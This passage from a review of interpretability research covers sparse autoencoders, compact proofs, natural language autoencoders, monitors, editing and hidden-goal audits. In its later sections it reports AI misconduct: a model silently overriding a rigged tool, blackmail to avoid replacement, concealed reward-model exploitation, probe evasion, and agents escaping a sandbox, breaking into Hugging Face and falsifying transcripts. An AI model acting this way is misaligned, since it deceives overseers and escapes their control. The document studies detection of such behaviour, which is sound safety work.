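If replacing each of four layers alone raises the loss by 1, and replacing all four together raises it by 2.5, not the sum of 4, the overinteraction is −1.5. With ordinary SAEs in Pythia-1.4B, overinteraction was strongly negative, especially when few features were active, so adding up single-layer results would overstate the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues' separately trained transcoders showed the opposite pattern. This is probably because SAEs on the residual stream replace everything in the stream, and the next layer's SAE cannot lose information that an earlier one has already discarded. MLP transcoders replace only each layer's own contribution, so their errors are more likely to accumulate. For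 residualised SAEs, overinteraction was much closer to zero once at least 80 features were active per layer, so single-layer results are a better guide to the combined effect.

The method has drawbacks. Residualised SAEs explained less of the variance in Pythia's activations than ordinary SAEs did (78–86% compared with 82–90%). With few active features, they did more damage when Poduval and colleagues replaced the layers one after another. In most settings, they were worse at removing an unwanted association from the model's activity without harming the task. The linear map could also hide real steps, as a cross-layer transcoder can, because it predicts later activity without showing how the layers in between produced it.

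### Worst-case noise in compact proofs

All these tests measure errors on sampled text. A stricter approach is to prove how large the errors can be. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 tiny transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

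One can prove a model's accuracy by running all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, but this quickly becomes impossible for larger models. An explanation can shorten the proof. If attention depends only on the size of each number, for example, one need not check every ordering. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The table shows three kinds of proof and a weaker version of the shortest one:

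| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| treat the model's paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| the same, with a cruder way of adding up error terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two proofs use the same explanation of the model and about the same amount of computation. The cruder proof's guarantee is half as large only because it allows for two parts of the calculation taking their worst values at the same time, even if no real input could produce both.

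Gross and colleagues found that the problem was worst for the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. The strongest pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so an approximation that keeps only this pattern has a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. In the earlier illustration with 17 layers, this is like having to assume a total error of 0.85 because one can't prove that the errors point in unrelated directions.

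The gap between the bound and the real error can still be informative. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a more accurate explanation should give a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this in proofs that assume a single dominant pattern in the attention scores. The guarantees tended to be higher for models where that pattern was more dominant.

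Bushnaq and colleagues ran a related test on their language model by searching for the most harmful way to remove pieces that their method had marked as unimportant. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Harmful combinations therefore exist in a real language model, even if ordinary text rarely produces them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good explanation need not survive every such attack.

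Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, understanding the model better would not necessarily tighten the proofs. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of how errors typically combine. The resulting bounds would not be certain, but they would still be useful in deeper models.

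## Deciding what a local finding can be used for

Gross and colleagues explained how a tiny one-layer model works but could prove only a modest accuracy for it from that explanation, so nobody can expect a guarantee about a large model. Many uses don't need one. An explanation that holds on a single prompt can help someone understand why a model gave one strange answer, though it falls far short of what a company would need to declare a model free of hidden goals.

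| Use | Where the finding has to hold | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one output | on one prompt | intervene on that prompt, or look for independent evidence |
| Monitoring or steering | on new text | score it on examples that played no part in finding it |
| Editing | on every wording of the target, and nowhere else | try rephrasings and unrelated tasks |
| Ruling out a hidden behaviour | across the whole model | no complete test exists |

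Ruling out a hidden behaviour is the hardest use of a local finding because any feature the auditor missed could be the one that matters. A detector doesn't have this problem. If it flags 70 of 100 bad transcripts and 9 of 900 harmless ones, the auditor knows how well it performs on that kind of text, even without knowing why it works.

A clean audit is strong evidence only if the audit was likely to find a problem. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden goal, and that an audit finds 60% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden goal is 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4%. If the audit finds 95% of hidden goals, the probability falls to about 0.6%. But researchers can measure the detection rate only on goals they already know about, usually because they planted them.

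### Explaining a single output

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a tool that describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a residual stream vector h from one layer and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector:

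loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Like an SAE, this is an autoencoder, but it encodes a vector h as a paragraph of text instead of a list of active features. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes the text, and another, the reconstructor, uses it to reconstruct h. Both are first trained on summaries of the text that produced h. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor reconstruct h accurately. The autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance in h.

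The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers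 concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. Explaining this one report doesn't require knowing whether Claude handles other rigged tools in the same way.

The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. Claude had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activity. When this steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time.

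The explanations often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. These checks cover only claims about the input text, which a reader can verify directly, and there is no comparable way to check claims about what the model was "thinking".

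It is therefore safest to treat an explanation as a lead to follow up by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to that language long before Claude wrote any of it, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

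### Monitoring and steering

A monitor has to work on text that nobody has read yet. Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual neurons could serve as monitors without training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words their outputs promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods.

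A classifier is therefore the better choice for someone with good labelled examples. Neurons are more attractive for a new problem that has no labelled examples, or when an auditor wants to know what the detector responds to. Neither result depends on whether most neurons are clean units, because the researchers needed only a few good ones.

One behaviour worth monitoring in agents is reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a shortcut its developers did not intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it efficiently enough for real-time use. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The UK's AI Security Institute is more cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques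 as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to monitor because nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction when conditions changed. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The flagged share was above 5% on 10 of 16 real evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the share. Steering Claude towards the idea of a test raised it, and steering Claude away lowered it.

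The measure is useful for comparisons, but a share of 20% doesn't mean that Claude puts the chance of a test at 20%. In one evaluation, where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the explanations showed suspicion of a test in fewer transcripts than Claude's writing did. The 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage where Claude voiced its suspicion, and even neighbouring tokens showed no sign of it.

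Monitors can also fail because a model learns to avoid them. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over training. Henry also quotes an answer from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who argues that an imperfect interpretability tool still adds value if its misses differ from those of other safeguards. If two monitors each miss 40% of bad transcripts, only 16% get past both when their misses are independent, but the full 40% get past when both miss the same transcripts.

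### Editing

Editing changes the model permanently, so side effects matter more than in monitoring. Removing a circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks is usually a poor way to edit, because other tasks rely on the same components.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a model with causal tracing gave almost no indication of which layer would be best to edit to change that fact. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that scrambles the subject of a sentence and then looks for the layers where restoring the original activity brings back the right answer. The researchers compared the tracing results with how well edits worked at different layers.

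An edit at one layer can override a fact stored at another because both layers add to the residual stream. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "Paris", and an edit makes layer 9 add 5 to the score for "Rome". The answer changes to "Rome", although layer 6 still stores the original fact and layer 9 never did. A successful edit at a layer is therefore no evidence that the fact was stored there, and knowing where a fact is stored doesn't identify the best layer at which to override it.

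In more recent work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher may be able to understand how the model recalls a fact even if there is no single place to edit it.

Attempts to make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge raise the same problem on a larger scale. Shone and Dunlap studied public models trained to forget a collection of text on cybersecurity, and found that unlearning which generalises seems to work much like a backdoor. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge therefore isn't enough to show that unlearning removed any of that knowledge.

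### Looking for a hidden goal

Researchers can measure an audit's detection rate by planting a goal in a model and asking auditors to find it. For one such test, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught Claude to exploit 47 of these biases, through habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited errors in the scoring.

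Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this root cause without seeing any training data. This is an advance for auditing, because success in earlier versions of the game had depended on access to that data. SAEs trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. However, the natural language autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, a plain text search worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing.

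An audit that finds nothing would mean little, because the result can depend on which layer the auditors examine. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. When they used autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, they found references to particular biases but not to reward models. Without that earlier work, an auditor might have chosen the later layer and missed the root cause. The game also had a definite goal to find, so it measures how often audits find that goal, not how much of the model they cover.

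### The hope for an MRI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes interpretability will eventually come close to such coverage. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he proposed an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

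His best argument is that deception makes behaviour unreliable as evidence. Asking a model whether it is deceptive won't settle the matter, and neither will watching it in tests it may recognise. Interpretability offers evidence that depends less on the model's cooperation.

Coverage is the main difficulty, as Amodei partly acknowledges. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those numbers, researchers had found at most 3%. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in October 2026 that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He was responding to Cammarata's essay on clean neurons, which Chris Potts of Stanford University considered little more than a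 hunch. The two percentages measure different things and neither is precise, but both are far too low to conclude that a model has no serious problems.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the search for mechanisms is the wrong approach. It compares language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. Its best argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of a model whose weights fill terabytes. What it leaves out will tend to be the rare cases where no simple rule works, and those are often the dangerous ones. This fits the scrambled malware request for which Ameisen and colleagues' graph consisted largely of error nodes.

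The essay also points to findings that did not generalise. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern disappeared on another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task, and those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind's SAEs also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The essay recommends representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining the mechanism. The author helped develop that approach, so he or she is not a neutral judge of the alternatives.

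One reply is that software can store millions of descriptions and search them for the few that matter to a question, so an explanation doesn't have to fit in one person's head. The essay's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" also looks too strong given the malformed training data and the auditing game. But natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation at once and don't trace circuits, so their success partly supports the essay's advice to start from a higher level. Neurons that steer about as well as trained methods are better evidence for working up from the parts.

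### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers have a similar dispute among themselves. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would work directly on safety problems, measuring its progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the new approach as based on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety problem and which researchers can test on today's models.

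Their motivating example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Henry gives the figures. In 100 scenarios designed to elicit harmful actions, Sonnet 4.5 never took one, but its output expressed suspicion of a test in over 80. Anthropic researchers found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. Some were the difference between the activations for "a fictional scenario" and for "a real scenario". Steering away from these directions reduced the stated suspicion. With some directions, it also raised the rate of harmful actions to as much as 8–9%, though the rate mostly stayed between 0 and 5%. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

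The experiment used no circuit or dictionary, yet it revealed something the original test had missed, which is a good argument for pragmatism. But it doesn't prove that Sonnet 4.5 was hiding bad intentions. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%.

The case for ambitious interpretability research is that simple methods can work without revealing when they will stop working. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits ambitious researchers with recognising that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, which pragmatists tend to underrate. A direction for "fictional scenario" does not explain how the model combines that idea with others to choose an action. The same post calls the ambitious programme very indirect and potentially impossible.

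The post proposes training AI assistants to understand other models. In its example, one network compresses a model's activity into a short list of concepts, and another has to predict the model's behaviour and answer questions from that list alone. More data and computation should make such an assistant better, and people can test many of its answers. But if the assistant doesn't mention a hidden goal, an auditor still has to work out whether it would have noticed one.

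Anthropic's own interpretability team has since become more pragmatic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now favoured research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

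One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that researchers need to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A third is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible.

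A case from July 2026 supports the point about investigations. OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry reports that outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these records, and the investigators found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Nobody examined the model's internal activity, as far as the published reports show.

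The new priorities suit uses for which a partial explanation is enough. Investigators can check a lead about one incident against other evidence, and they can come to trust a monitor through its record on new data. But less of the team's work now goes towards the complete understanding needed to rule out a hidden goal. Lindsey doesn't claim that monitors can replace that understanding, and thinks the tools that translate activity into text aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
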